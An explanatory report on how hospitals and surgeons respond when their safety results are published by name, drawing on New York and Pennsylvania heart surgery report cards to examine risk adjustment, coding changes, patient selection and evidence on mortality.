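# How organizations behave when their safety results are published by name

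## How publishing named safety results is supposed to change behaviour

Named publication means publishing safety results under the name of the organization or person they concern. The results may be deaths after an operation, injuries at a factory, crashes of a company's vehicles, or errors that hospital staff report. Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, trace the practice to Florence Nightingale, who published death rates for military hospitals in 1863. They date its modern form to the late 1980s, when New York State began publishing death rates after heart surgery for each hospital and each surgeon. Regulators have since applied the idea to workplaces, mines and self-driving cars. It is now an open question whether anyone should publish counts of AI incidents by developer.

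A regulator that publishes each organization's harms by name wants the organization to make its work safer. The organization may do that, but it may also turn away the cases most likely to go badly, record its cases differently, look less hard for harm, or report less of what it finds. Any of these responses can lower the published number, and a reader who has only the number cannot tell which of them happened.

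Most of the research and much of the vocabulary come from health care. A report card is a public document, issued regularly, that gives each hospital's or surgeon's outcomes for one procedure. A league table is a public ranking of organizations by one score. The best-known report cards cover two treatments for blocked heart arteries. Coronary artery bypass grafting (CABG) is open surgery that routes blood around the blockage. In percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI, or angioplasty), a doctor opens the artery through a catheter.

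### From a printed number to safer work

Published safety results have three audiences: the public, the regulator and the named party. The public includes patients, doctors who refer them and employers who buy health insurance, all of whom choose between hospitals. Regulators can act on the figures directly. In New York, a committee made up largely of heart specialists reviews the results, advises the state on which hospitals and surgeons may need special attention, and has visited some hospitals, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018). A named hospital can read its own results and look for what went wrong.

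Only the public needs publication to see safety results. A regulator that collects the data already has them and could send each hospital its figures privately. Surgeons also studied their own results long before outsiders saw them. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes heart surgeons in the 1950s and 1960s documenting their operations to refine their technique, mainly for an audience of other surgeons. The argument for publishing names therefore has to rest on what public knowledge adds.

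Berwick, James and Coye (2003), in *Connections between quality measurement and improvement*, described two routes from measurement to better care. On the selection route, patients, or people choosing on their behalf, move to better providers, which improves average care even if no provider changes anything. On the change route, a provider learns where its results are poor and fixes its work. Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, point out that the routes connect, because a hospital that fears losing patients has a reason to fix its work. Either route can fail. Berwick and colleagues thought the people who could choose lacked the skill, knowledge and motivation to use the data, and that health care organizations lacked the capacity to change. Selection also fails when a patient has only one hospital within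 reach.

Publishing results may also change behaviour through reputation. A hospital may care about its public image apart from the number of patients it treats. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) notes that a hospital with a bad reputation may lose referrals and struggle to recruit doctors and nurses. The paper also considers the possibility that professional pride is enough. Clinicians who see that their results are poor would then want to do better because their profession expects it of them, without any pressure from the public.

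A confidential report should work about as well as a published one if organizations improve out of pride, but it should achieve little if they improve to protect their reputation or keep customers. Most advocates of publication lean towards the second explanation, according to Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* On that view, the report has to circulate widely and make it easy to see who did well and who did badly. A report that is posted on a website to satisfy a disclosure law, but that nobody reads, would be not much different from a private one.

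Testing whether publication changes behaviour requires a comparison group. Most early studies compared performance before and after a release, but death rates can fall for other reasons, such as better drugs. A difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in places where a publication policy applied with the change in places where it did not. It still assumes that results in both would have followed parallel trends without the policy.

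### Improving the figure alone

Gaming means improving the published figure without improving safety. Some writers use the word more narrowly. Li and Evans (2022), in *Incentivizing performance in health care*, use it only for manipulating behaviour, such as cherry-picking patients, and call the manipulation of data "misrepresentation". The distinction matters in practice because an auditor with the medical records may catch a false entry, but there may be no record of a patient the hospital turned away.

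Patient selection is accepting or refusing patients because of their likely effect on the published result. A surgeon whose death rate will be published may decline an operation with a one-in-five risk of death, even when leaving the patient untreated is more dangerous. The New York State Department of Health counts it as progress that hospitals have refined their patient criteria and directed patients to the appropriate surgeon. Sending a frail patient to a more experienced surgeon does improve safety, but refusing that patient to protect a published death rate does not. The first surgeon's figures will look the same either way, and outsiders cannot see the motive.

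In a coding change, an organization records its cases differently, which changes the published figure but not the care. Staff may start noting every illness a patient arrives with, so the patient looks sicker on paper, or they may file a death under a category the report leaves out. Some of this is honest, since fuller notes may be more accurate.

An organization can also look less carefully for harm, or not report harm it has found. Underreporting means failing to report events that belong in the count, whether nobody noticed them or somebody withheld them.

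*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of performance targets in the English health service, argues that how much gaming to expect depends on motive and opportunity. It sorts the people being measured into four types. "Saints" disclose their own failures, as St George's, an English hospital trust, did when it twice drew attention to bad runs in its heart and lung transplant programme and chose to suspend the work. "Honest triers" do not volunteer their failures but do not manipulate the data either. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the regulator's goals but game the figures when they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. If a candid hospital loses its good name while a neighbour that games the figures prospers, other candid hospitals may become less candid. Bevan and Hood connect this with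 Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

A regulator who does not know the mix of honest organizations and ones that game their targets cannot tell what good figures mean. Bevan and Hood list four explanations for such figures. The organization may have performed well overall. It may have done the measured work well by neglecting work that nobody measures. It may have met the letter of the target while defeating its purpose, or it may have missed the target and altered the data to hide it.

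### What a count of incidents contains

The opportunity for gaming depends a good deal on where the figure comes from. An outcome measure is a count or rate of results, such as deaths, rather than of staff actions. The most reliable ones come from complete records. Deaths are clearly defined and easy to count. In New York, the health department supplements hospitals' reports with state and city death data and a national death index to find patients who died after leaving hospital but within 30 days of surgery.

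An incident report is an account of an error, harm or near miss filed by the people or organization involved. It exists only because someone noticed the event and chose to write it up. "No report does not equal no occurrence," as *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery* puts it. The number that reaches print is therefore a product of four quantities:

published count = exposure × true harm rate × share detected × share of detected events reported

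Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could occur, such as the number of operations, miles driven or conversations. For a hospital, it might be the number of admissions. As an example, suppose two invented hospitals are the same size and no patient suffers more than one harm.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients harmed | 500 (5%) | 800 (8%) |
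| Harms detected | 300 (60% of harms) | 200 (25% of harms) |
| Harms reported and published | 240 (80% of those detected) | 120 (60% of those detected) |

Hospital A harms 300 fewer patients than its rival but publishes twice as many harms, 240 compared with 120. Dividing by admissions does not help, because both hospitals admit the same number of patients. Hospital A could match its rival's 120 next year without harming fewer patients, by reporting 40% of the harms it detects instead of 80%. The published count can also hide a real improvement. If Hospital A cut its harm rate from 5% to 4% while raising detection from 60% to 75%, and still reported 80% of the harms it detected, it would publish 240 again.

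Low shares like these occur in practice. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) identifies harm independently of what hospitals report. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that a quarter of hospitalized patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, suffered harm in October 2018. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events, Limiting Information*, published in 2025, the inspectors checked whether the hospitals' own systems had captured those events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the systems had missed 49% of them, and the inspectors could not determine whether another 16% had been captured. In nearly half of the missed cases, staff did not regard the event as harm.

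HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, but hospitals reported five. Fifteen events is a small sample, but if hospitals generally captured and reported events at the same rates, the authorities would learn of between one in nine and one in six of the harms that hospitals were required to report.

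The share of harm events that hospitals detect also changes over time. In 2012, HHS OIG found that hospitals missed 86% of them. Taken at face value, the improvement in detection since then would have multiplied a published count by at least 2.5, even if harm to patients had not changed.

Surveillance bias is the tendency of organizations that look harder for harm to record more of it. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, looked for it in recorded blood clots after surgery, using Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least often for clots averaged 32 scans and 5.0 recorded clots per 1,000 patients, while the quarter that scanned most often averaged 167 scans and 13.5 clots.

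Doctors order scans because they suspect clots, so part of that gap may reflect real differences between patients. But hospitals with more accreditations and other marks of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often and still recorded more clots, 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8. More diligent searching would explain that. A hospital might draw the lesson that MJA InSight (2013) quoted from a Professor Day, "don't look for VTEs [clots of this kind] and you won't find them".

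### Adjusting for how sick the patients were

Counts of deaths largely avoid the detection problem and raise a different one. A hospital that takes the sickest patients will lose more of them, however good its surgeons are. Risk adjustment is a statistical correction for how sick a provider's patients were before treatment. New York collects about 40 characteristics of each heart surgery patient, works out from statewide experience which of them predict death and how strongly, and so gives each patient a predicted probability of dying. The average of those probabilities is the hospital's expected death rate, meaning the rate it would have had if it had performed exactly as the state as a whole did. Then:

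risk-adjusted mortality rate = (observed death rate ÷ expected death rate) × statewide death rate

In 2015, 130 of New York's 8,356 coronary bypass (CABG) patients died, or 1.56%. The death rate was 3.14% at Maimonides Medical Center and 2.11% at Buffalo General. But Maimonides had sicker patients, with an expected death rate of 2.28%, compared with 1.25% at Buffalo. After adjusting for patient risk, Maimonides had the lower rate, at 2.14% to Buffalo's 2.62%.

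The formula adjusts only for a patient's recorded characteristics. Suppose those characteristics predict a 5% chance of dying, but the patient's actual chance is 20%. Operating on that patient raises the surgeon's likely number of deaths by four times as much as it raises the number the formula predicts. The health department concedes that its data do not always reflect the full risk for patients in cardiogenic shock, a heart condition with dangerously low blood pressure.

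A hospital can also lower its adjusted death rate by recording more of its patients' illnesses. A hospital with an observed rate of 2% and an expected rate of 1.5% has an adjusted rate of 2.08%. If more complete coding of the same patients raises the expected rate to 2%, the adjusted rate falls to the state average of 1.56%, even though the number of deaths hasn't changed. The department reviews samples of medical records to find coding problems and makes hospitals correct them.

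No adjustment removes chance, which affects the results of providers with few cases most. The hospital that New York lists as University Hospital-Upstate performed 31 CABG operations in 2015, and one patient died, giving it an adjusted death rate of 4.75%, the second worst of 38 hospitals. If that patient had lived, the rate would have been zero and the hospital would have tied for best. The department's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates compatible with the result, ran from 0.06% to 26.44%. University Hospital-Brooklyn, with six deaths in 36 operations, was the only one of the 38 hospitals whose interval excluded the state average. A league table would still have ranked the other 37. Individual surgeons operate on fewer patients than hospitals do, so their rates vary even more, and New York pools three years of operations when it publishes them.

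## Falling death rates and changing patient records in New York heart surgery

New York has run report cards on heart surgery for longer than anyone else. The programme grew out of figures the state health commissioner received in 1988, which showed that death rates after heart surgery had differed widely between hospitals for several years. Nobody could say how much of the difference came from poor care and how much from sicker patients.

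The agency that runs Medicare began publishing hospital death rates in 1986, using insurance claims. Normand and Shahian (2007), in *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling*, recall that critics attacked those reports for taking too little account of how ill patients were, and that one institution with a high death rate turned out to be a hospice. The agency stopped publishing the rates in 1994. New York had already set up its own registry in 1989, which collected clinical details of each heart surgery patient from hospitals. Among 7,596 people who had open heart surgery in the first half of that year, unadjusted death rates ranged from 2.2% at one hospital to 14.3% at another.

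In December 1990 the health department published each hospital's 1989 results for coronary bypass surgery (CABG), including the number of operations and the observed, expected and risk-adjusted death rates. It withheld surgeons' names because officials thought that one surgeon did too few operations in a year for their death rate to mean much, and that readers would misinterpret it. In May 1991 the Los Angeles Times article *Are Patients Entitled to Know Doctor's Record of Competence* described a New York surgeon, "Dr. X", who had lost 17 of every 100 bypass patients in the previous year, while some colleagues had lost fewer than five of every 100. The department knew Dr. X's identity but would not disclose it.

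By then the newspaper *Newsday* had sued for the surgeons' figures under the state's Freedom of Information Law. It won and printed them in December 1991. *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics* (Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono, 1996) gives the department's side of what followed. Doctors were furious. The state's own advisory committee of heart specialists voted overwhelmingly to recommend that hospitals submit their data in a form that hid which surgeon had operated. That would have ended the publicity, but the department wanted to know how far a surgeon's skill affected the results, and it couldn't find out without knowing who had operated. In 1992 the two sides agreed that the state would pool three years of operations and name only surgeons who had done at least 200 of them at a single hospital in that time.

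Early press coverage had not helped, because reporters ranked the hospitals and treated gaps of a few tenths of a percentage point as real differences. From 1992 the department kept trying to influence how journalists covered the results, and Chassin and colleagues were pleased to see later stories focus on what hospitals had done to improve.

### A 41% fall, and what went into it

Hannan and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, followed all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery without any other major heart procedure from 1989 to 1992 at the 30 New York hospitals that offered it. The risk-adjusted mortality rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45%, a drop of 41%. Hannan's team credited the new data, which had prompted improvement work at hospitals around the state.

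The observed death rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. To account for the rest of the 41% fall in the adjusted rate, the expected death rate must have risen by about a third. On paper, the patients of 1992 were considerably sicker than those of 1989. If their recorded risk had stayed level, the adjusted rate would have fallen only to about 3.29%. So roughly half of the improvement, 0.84 of 1.72 percentage points, depends on patients really having become that much sicker.

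The effect appears only when researchers apply the same risk weights to several years of data, as Hannan's team did. For each annual report card, the state recalculates the weights so that expected deaths across the state equal observed deaths. A hospital that records more illness then gains only relative to other hospitals in the state, and if they all record more to the same degree, none gains. When the weights stay fixed over several years, recording more illness can make every hospital in the state appear to improve at once.

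### Sicker patients or fuller records

*Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) examined the conditions that New York hospitals recorded for bypass patients. Between 1989 and 1991, the share listed with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4%. Congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, rose from 1.7% to 7.6%, and kidney failure from 0.4% to 2.8%. Some increase is plausible, since angioplasty was taking over milder cases and leaving harder ones to surgeons. But it seems unlikely that heart failure became more than four times as common among surgical patients in two years. Green and Wintfeld concluded that a good part of the fall in adjusted mortality came from changes in record keeping rather than in surgery.

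A hypothetical hospital shows how strong the effect can be. It performs 500 operations in a state where the average death rate is 2.8%, and 15 of its patients die. Its surgeons change nothing, but its staff start recording every illness patients already have when they arrive.

| | Before fuller recording | After fuller recording |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 500 | 500 |
| Deaths | 15 (3.0%) | 15 (3.0%) |
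| Expected deaths | 12.5 (2.5%) | 17.5 (3.5%) |
| Risk-adjusted mortality rate | 3.0 ÷ 2.5 × 2.8 = 3.36% | 3.0 ÷ 3.5 × 2.8 = 2.40% |

The hospital moves from worse than average to better than average. To get the same result through better surgery, without changing its records, it would have had to save four or five of the 15 patients who died.

The hospital can get the five additional expected deaths it needs by changing only some of its charts. If a newly recorded illness adds five percentage points to a patient's predicted risk, recording it for 100 patients is enough. Some conditions add more. In the model that Normand and Shahian fitted to Massachusetts patients from 2002, cardiogenic shock roughly tripled the odds of death, which would raise a patient's predicted risk from 5% to about 14%. But few patients meet the criteria for cardiogenic shock, and an unusual number of cases at one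 hospital is the kind of pattern auditors look for.

The table cannot distinguish a hospital that cheats from one that has started keeping more careful records. If a patient has had lung disease for years and nobody used to tick the box, ticking it corrects an error that made the hospital look worse than it was. If a clerk ticks the same box for a patient with a lingering cough, the record is false. Some cases fall in between. A patient who catches pneumonia after a badly managed operation may be recorded as having arrived with it, and the hospital then gets credit for taking on a hard case when its own care caused the pneumonia. These differences matter a great deal when judging whether a hospital deserves its place in a report card, but much less for the statewide trend, because honest and dishonest additions both make mortality appear to fall faster than it did.

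The state replied that hospitals had under-recorded risk factors at first and were now recording them properly, and that the department had revised some definitions as it refined the model. It also cited its audits. The department checked hospitals' patient lists against the statewide discharge database to make sure no patients were missing. Independent auditors then compared a sample of registry entries with the medical records. According to Chassin and colleagues, in each audit the expected death rate calculated from the audited data did not differ significantly from the rate calculated from the hospitals' submissions. The auditors did find problems at individual hospitals, and the department told two to recode some of their data.

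That is decent evidence against widespread fraud but weaker evidence on the trend, because the department held its first audit in 1989 and began annual audits only in 1992, and most of the jump that Green and Wintfeld documented fell in between. The two halves of the state's defence also conflict somewhat. If hospitals had been leaving many illnesses out of the registry in 1989, that year's auditors should have found expected death rates that were too low, and they did not. Perhaps the sample was too small. Or perhaps doctors in 1989 were not writing those illnesses in the medical record either, so the registry and the record would have matched. An audit would miss the effect of broader definitions in the same way.

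Hospitals can also move a death out of the count. New York and Massachusetts based their report cards on "isolated" CABG, meaning bypass surgery with no other heart operation. Normand and Shahian describe how a surgeon who expects a bad outcome could add a trivial extra step, such as closing a small hole between the heart's upper chambers, to shift the patient into an unreported category. A hospital could also transfer a dying patient elsewhere, a practice Florence Nightingale noticed in London. New York's 30-day count now includes deaths after such transfers.

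Massachusetts prepared for these problems before it published its first report card, which covered operations in 2002. It ruled that closing the small hole in the heart did not change an operation's category. Auditors examined 500 cases, including every death, and three senior surgeons reviewed another 724 charts, concentrating on the entries that counted most in the risk model and on operations filed as "CABG plus other". The surgeons made 835 changes, each by unanimous agreement, which is a lot for a state with 4,603 isolated bypass operations that year. Many of the changes may have corrected slips or settled disputes over definitions, so they do not show that anyone cheated, but they suggest that published figures could shift considerably when nobody checks this closely.

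### Deaths also fell where nobody published

Even after allowing for changes in record keeping, New York's observed death rate fell by a fifth in three years. Judging whether publication caused the decline requires a comparison with other states. Peterson and colleagues (1998) used national Medicare data, which did not rely on hospitals' reports to New York's registry. As California Healthline's *Cardiac Care* reported, deaths after bypass surgery among New York's Medicare patients fell by 33% between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% across the country. By 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted rate of any state. If New York's death rate had fallen only as much as the nation's, it would have been about a fifth higher in 1992.

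This is the best evidence that something in New York worked, although it covers only patients aged 65 or over and does not establish that publication was the cause. New York began collecting data in 1989, and the first hospital figures came out in December 1990, so nearly all the operations of 1989 and 1990 took place before the public had seen any figures. Normand and Shahian point out that a hospital that gathers and analyses its own results has to face bad ones, and may change its staff and procedures, long before those results are published.

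Northern New England allows a rough test of that idea. Surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont had found much the same problem as New York. Between 1987 and 1989, death rates at their five heart surgery centres ranged from 3.1% to 6.3%, and risk adjustment did not remove the difference. The surgeons voluntarily pooled their data and shared the results confidentially among themselves. Relias Media's *Cutting bypass variation, collaborative saves lives* reports that the group examined what patients were dying of and found that one cause, a heart too weak to keep blood circulating after the operation, explained 80% of the variation between surgeons. Most of those patients had gone into surgery with hearts that pumped normally. So the trouble lay in how well surgeons protected the heart muscle during the operation. They could not have learned this from a published death rate, and they began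 to work out which steps were at fault.

Northern New England ended up tied with New York for the lowest bypass mortality in the country. In Peterson's comparison, it was the only region to match New York's combination of rapid improvement and a low death rate.

Ghali, Ash and colleagues (1997), in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, compared the falls in mortality that New York and northern New England had announced with the trend in Massachusetts, which then had neither public report cards nor a statewide programme of outcome reporting. Mortality among Massachusetts bypass patients, measured in 1990, 1992 and 1994, fell by about as much. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, summarise the result for 1990 to 1992 as no significant difference between Massachusetts and New York. Massachusetts continued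 to improve, and in 2002, two years before its first report card, 2.19% of its bypass patients died within 30 days, which Normand and Shahian thought was arguably among the lowest rates any state had ever reported.

Peterson's and Ghali's findings can both be true, because New York did better than the average state but no better than two neighbouring areas with strong heart surgery. Massachusetts had leading teaching hospitals, and northern New England had an unusually committed group of surgeons, so neither shows how New York would have done without intervention. But their results do make it hard to argue that publication was necessary. New York introduced measurement, feedback to hospitals, state oversight and publicity within about three years, so a statewide death rate cannot separate their effects.

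### Who reacted to the reports

Another way to find out what publicity added is to see who changed their behaviour after each release. Publication can send patients to better hospitals only if the reports identify those hospitals, and they did. In *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006), Jha and Epstein examined the programme from 1989 to 2002 from the position of a patient who could see only the latest report, which described operations done some years earlier. Patients who chose a top-performing hospital or surgeon from that report were about half as likely to die as those who chose from the bottom quarter. MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share* gives risk-adjusted death rates of 1.58% for patients of the best tenth of surgeons and 3.20% for patients of the worst tenth. For hospitals the rates were 1.59%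 and 2.78%.

The information was good, but patients made almost no use of it. Jha and Epstein found no link between a hospital's results and its later share of patients. According to the state's own figures, hospitals with significantly high mortality in 1989 treated 8.7% of New York's bypass patients that year and 9.5% in 1993.

Cutler and colleagues did find a change when they looked at monthly operations at hospitals the state had publicly marked as having high mortality. In the year after its first such mark, a hospital did about five fewer bypass operations a month, out of an average of nearly 50. After that, the estimates were too uncertain to tell whether the loss continued. All of the decline was among healthier patients, who have more time to shop around. Hospitals marked as unusually good had no measurable increase. These findings do not really contradict Jha and Epstein, because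 a 10% drop at a few hospitals for a year could easily go undetected in a study of market share over a decade. The drop may also have happened because surgeons at the marked hospitals operated less or left, rather than because patients went elsewhere.

Most patients go where their cardiologist sends them, and New York's cardiologists read the reports but don't act on them much. In a survey during the 1990s, to which only a third replied, 38% said that the report cards had affected their referrals. Brown, Epstein and Schneider (2013), in *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists*, repeated the survey in 2011, after two decades of publication. According to Newswise's *Study Shows Cardiac Surgeon Report Cards Do Not Influence Referrals*, 94% of the 317 cardiologists whose answers were counted knew about the surgeons' report cards, but only 25% said that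 these had a moderate or substantial influence on their referrals, and 71% had not discussed them with any patient. Normand and Shahian cite a New York study in which patients in managed care plans were less likely than others to have surgery at a low-mortality hospital, even though health insurers had their own analysts and could choose which hospitals they paid for.

Jha and Epstein found that after a report card came out, 20% of surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped doing bypass surgery in New York, compared with 5% of the rest. This selection improves average care even if no patient reads the report card, because patients go to other surgeons when these surgeons stop operating.

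The report cards' role in these departures is less certain. MDedge reports that the 31 surgeons who left had a median age of 61, and ten of the 18 who answered the researchers' questions said the report card had played no part, though surgeons may not like to admit that it did. Some of the risk also moved out of New York, because nine of the 25 leavers whom Jha and Epstein could trace were still doing bypass operations elsewhere. Departures cannot account for the whole improvement, since an analysis of 1989 to 1992 found that adjusted mortality had fallen among surgeons at every level of yearly volume.

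Hospitals with bad results seem to have improved as well. Cutler and colleagues estimate that a hospital's adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points in the year after its first high-mortality mark, from an average of 3.82% beforehand, and that the gain lasted about three years. Hospitals with good marks showed no such improvement. The estimate probably overstates the effect of publication, because a hospital gets a bad mark partly through bad luck, which tends not to last. The hospitals with the worst marks also had the most to gain from recording their patients' illnesses more fully, and the study, like the others, relied on the registry that held those records. Still, a fall of nearly a third is large, and at least one hospital did change its care. Dziuban and colleagues (1994), in *How a New York Cardiac Surgery Program Uses Outcomes Data*, traced their own hospital's poor results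 to emergency patients, and the staff began to stabilise those patients before operating.

Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, asked why surgeons and hospitals would respond to published results when so few patients were leaving. He studied Pennsylvania, which also published surgeons' results. Surgeons there already knew how many of their patients had died, but they didn't know how that compared with colleagues' results after adjusting for differences between patients until the report card showed them. Kolstad estimated how much business surgeons stood to gain or lose from the published results, and how they responded to that prospect. He then estimated their separate response to learning something new about their own performance that did not affect patients' choices. The second response was about four times as large as the first.

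This finding fits New York, where patients put so little pressure on anyone, and it supports the view that professional pride explains much of the improvement. It complicates the case for publishing names, because a surgeon can learn of a poor ranking privately, as surgeons in northern New England in effect did. But publication also informs colleagues, neighbours and the local paper, and Kolstad's method cannot fully separate a surgeon's wish to do better from the wish not to look bad in front of them. The wish not to look bad could also lead a surgeon to turn away the patients most likely to die.

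## Which heart patients were operated on in New York and Pennsylvania

A published death rate leaves out the patients a surgeon turns away, whether they recover on medication, find another surgeon or die. In practice, risk adjustment removes only part of the temptation to refuse very sick patients.

### Why a surgeon might refuse a patient despite risk adjustment

Suppose 100 patients need bypass surgery (CABG) and have identical entries in the state's registry. Ninety of them have a 1% chance of dying after the operation. The other ten are much sicker, in ways that are obvious to the surgeon but that the registry does not record. Of these ten, 20% will die with surgery and 40% without it.

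If the surgeon operates on all 100 patients, 2.9 are expected to die (0.9 of the 90 and two of the ten), and the published mortality is 2.9%. If the surgeon refuses the ten, only 0.9 of the 90 are expected to die after surgery, and the published mortality falls to 1%. But four of the ten are then expected to die without surgery, so total expected deaths rise from 2.9 to 4.9.

Risk adjustment doesn't help here, because the formula gives all 100 patients the same predicted risk. It helps only somewhat if the form captures part of the difference in risk. For example, the formula might predict a 10% risk for the ten sick patients, because most people with the same entries are less ill, and the correct 1% for everyone else. A surgeon who operates on all 100 would then average 2.9 deaths when the formula predicts 1.9, which makes the adjusted rate 53% above the state average. If the surgeon refuses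 the ten sick patients, the adjusted rate returns to the state average.

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues think gaps like this are normal because doctors usually know more about a patient than even a very detailed clinical database contains. A registry may accurately record that someone has diabetes or heart failure, but not how severe it is.

A surgeon can have reason to refuse a patient even when the formula predicts the risk exactly. A surgeon might have had three deaths this year against three expected, in a state where the average death rate is 3%. Another patient then arrives whose true and predicted risks of death are both 20%. The surgeon's adjusted rate will fall from 3% to 2.8% if the patient lives and rise to 3.75% if the patient dies. The rate stays at 3% on average, but a surgeon who fears a bad rating more than they want a good one will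 refuse the patient.

Surgeons had some reason for that fear. Pennsylvania began publishing bypass results for hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues found that the ratings reduced the number of operations performed by poorly rated and unrated surgeons but did not increase the number performed by highly rated ones.

Weaker surgeons may have an extra reason to avoid the sick. Dranove and colleagues suppose that skill matters most in difficult cases, so a mediocre surgeon who sticks to easy ones is hard to tell from a good one. Chen (2011), in *Why are health care report cards so bad (good)?*, built a game-theoretic model with a different result. If all providers draw on the same mix of patients, report cards with several measures reveal who is good, and no provider needs to turn patients away. But referring doctors may send different mixes to different providers,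 and then the better provider may be the one who has to shun patients to prove their quality.

It also matters whether a report names hospitals or surgeons. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, argues that publishing hospitals' results may encourage surgeons to pass hard cases to the colleague best able to handle them, since that raises the hospital's score. Publishing surgeons' results gives each surgeon a reason to avoid hard cases.

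The ten sick patients might also go to a better surgeon, or they might have been poor candidates for surgery in the first place. These variations on the example show what each outcome would do to the figures:

| What happens to the ten sickest patients | Surgeon's published mortality | Expected deaths among all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon operates and 20% die | 2.9% | 2.9 |
| They have no surgery and 40% die | 1.0% | 4.9 |
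| A better surgeon operates and 12% die | 1.0% | 2.1 |
| They have no surgery, which suits them better, and 10% die | 1.0% | 1.9 |

So the surgical death rate is not enough to tell whether report cards helped or hurt. That requires data on everyone who might have had the operation, including those who did not have it.

### Following heart attack patients instead of operations

Dranove and colleagues found such a group in people admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Because a heart attack is an emergency, patients nearly always stay at the hospital they first reach, so hospitals have little chance to choose among them. Many of these patients are candidates for bypass surgery. In 1994, 16% of older heart attack patients had a bypass within a year, and those patients made up about a quarter of all older bypass patients.

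The researchers used Medicare claims from 1987 to 1994, covering almost 1.8 million heart attack patients and nearly a million bypass patients nationwide. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with the other states in a difference-in-differences analysis. They treated report cards as taking effect in 1991 in New York and 1993 in Pennsylvania, then repeated the analysis using 1993 for both because New York's early reports did not name surgeons.

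The study measured how sick patients were by hospital spending on each patient in the year before admission and the number of days each spent in hospital that year. These figures have a big advantage over the state registries because a surgeon's staff can't change last year's bills, so the dispute over coding in New York doesn't affect them. They are crude, though. About 70% of heart attack patients had no hospital spending in the previous year, and a person with a badly damaged heart who had so far stayed out of hospital would count as healthy.

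The averages, adjusted for inflation, already show a difference:

| | Bypass patients' prior-year spending, 1990 | 1994 | Change | Change for heart attack patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% | +8.5% |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | $5,015 | $4,934 | −1.6% | +8.6% |
| All states without these report cards | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% | +9.4% |

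Spending on heart attack patients rose at about the same pace everywhere, but bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were getting healthier. In the full analysis, bypass patients' prior illness fell by 3.7% to 5.3% relative to other states, depending on the measure and the starting date, while heart attack patients showed no similar fall.

Surgeons operated on more of the healthier patients, which would lower the average even if they refused no one. The share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among those who had, the rate hardly changed relative to the rest of the country, but it fell by almost a percentage point, from a base of about 9%, when Dranove's team compared New York and Pennsylvania only with their three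 neighbours. The evidence that healthier patients had more bypass operations is therefore stronger than the evidence that the sickest patients had fewer.

The sicker patients did not get angioplasty instead, as their angioplasty rate fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points from a base of 8.8%. Fewer heart attack patients also had bypass surgery, angioplasty or a diagnostic catheter examination within a day of admission. Dranove and colleagues take these delays as a further sign of selection, since deciding who should treat a difficult patient and arranging it takes time.

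Some of that time may have been useful. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals in the two states stayed about as sick as before, while those at other hospitals became 11% to 19% less sick. Heart attack patients at teaching hospitals became sicker as measured by spending, but the estimate based on days in hospital was too imprecise to confirm this. Patients within each hospital also became more alike. The researchers had no reliable direct measure of hospital quality, so they assumed that teaching hospitals were better. If they were, report cards had moved sick patients to the hospitals best able to treat them.

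### Worse results for sicker patients

Sick patients' results got worse, even though better matching should have helped them. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points more than among healthier ones, a large effect given that the rate for all heart attack patients was 9.4% in 1994. Repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point more, against an overall rate of 5.5%. Healthier patients had slightly less heart failure. Hospital spending rose for both groups. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had left patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

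The evidence that deaths rose was weak. Among all heart attack patients, one-year mortality rose by an estimated 0.45 percentage points on a base of 33%. This was borderline statistically significant with one of the two starting dates used for New York's report cards and not significant with the other. For sicker patients, the estimated rise was 0.82 points, which was significant when both states' report cards were counted from 1993 but not when New York's were counted from 1991.

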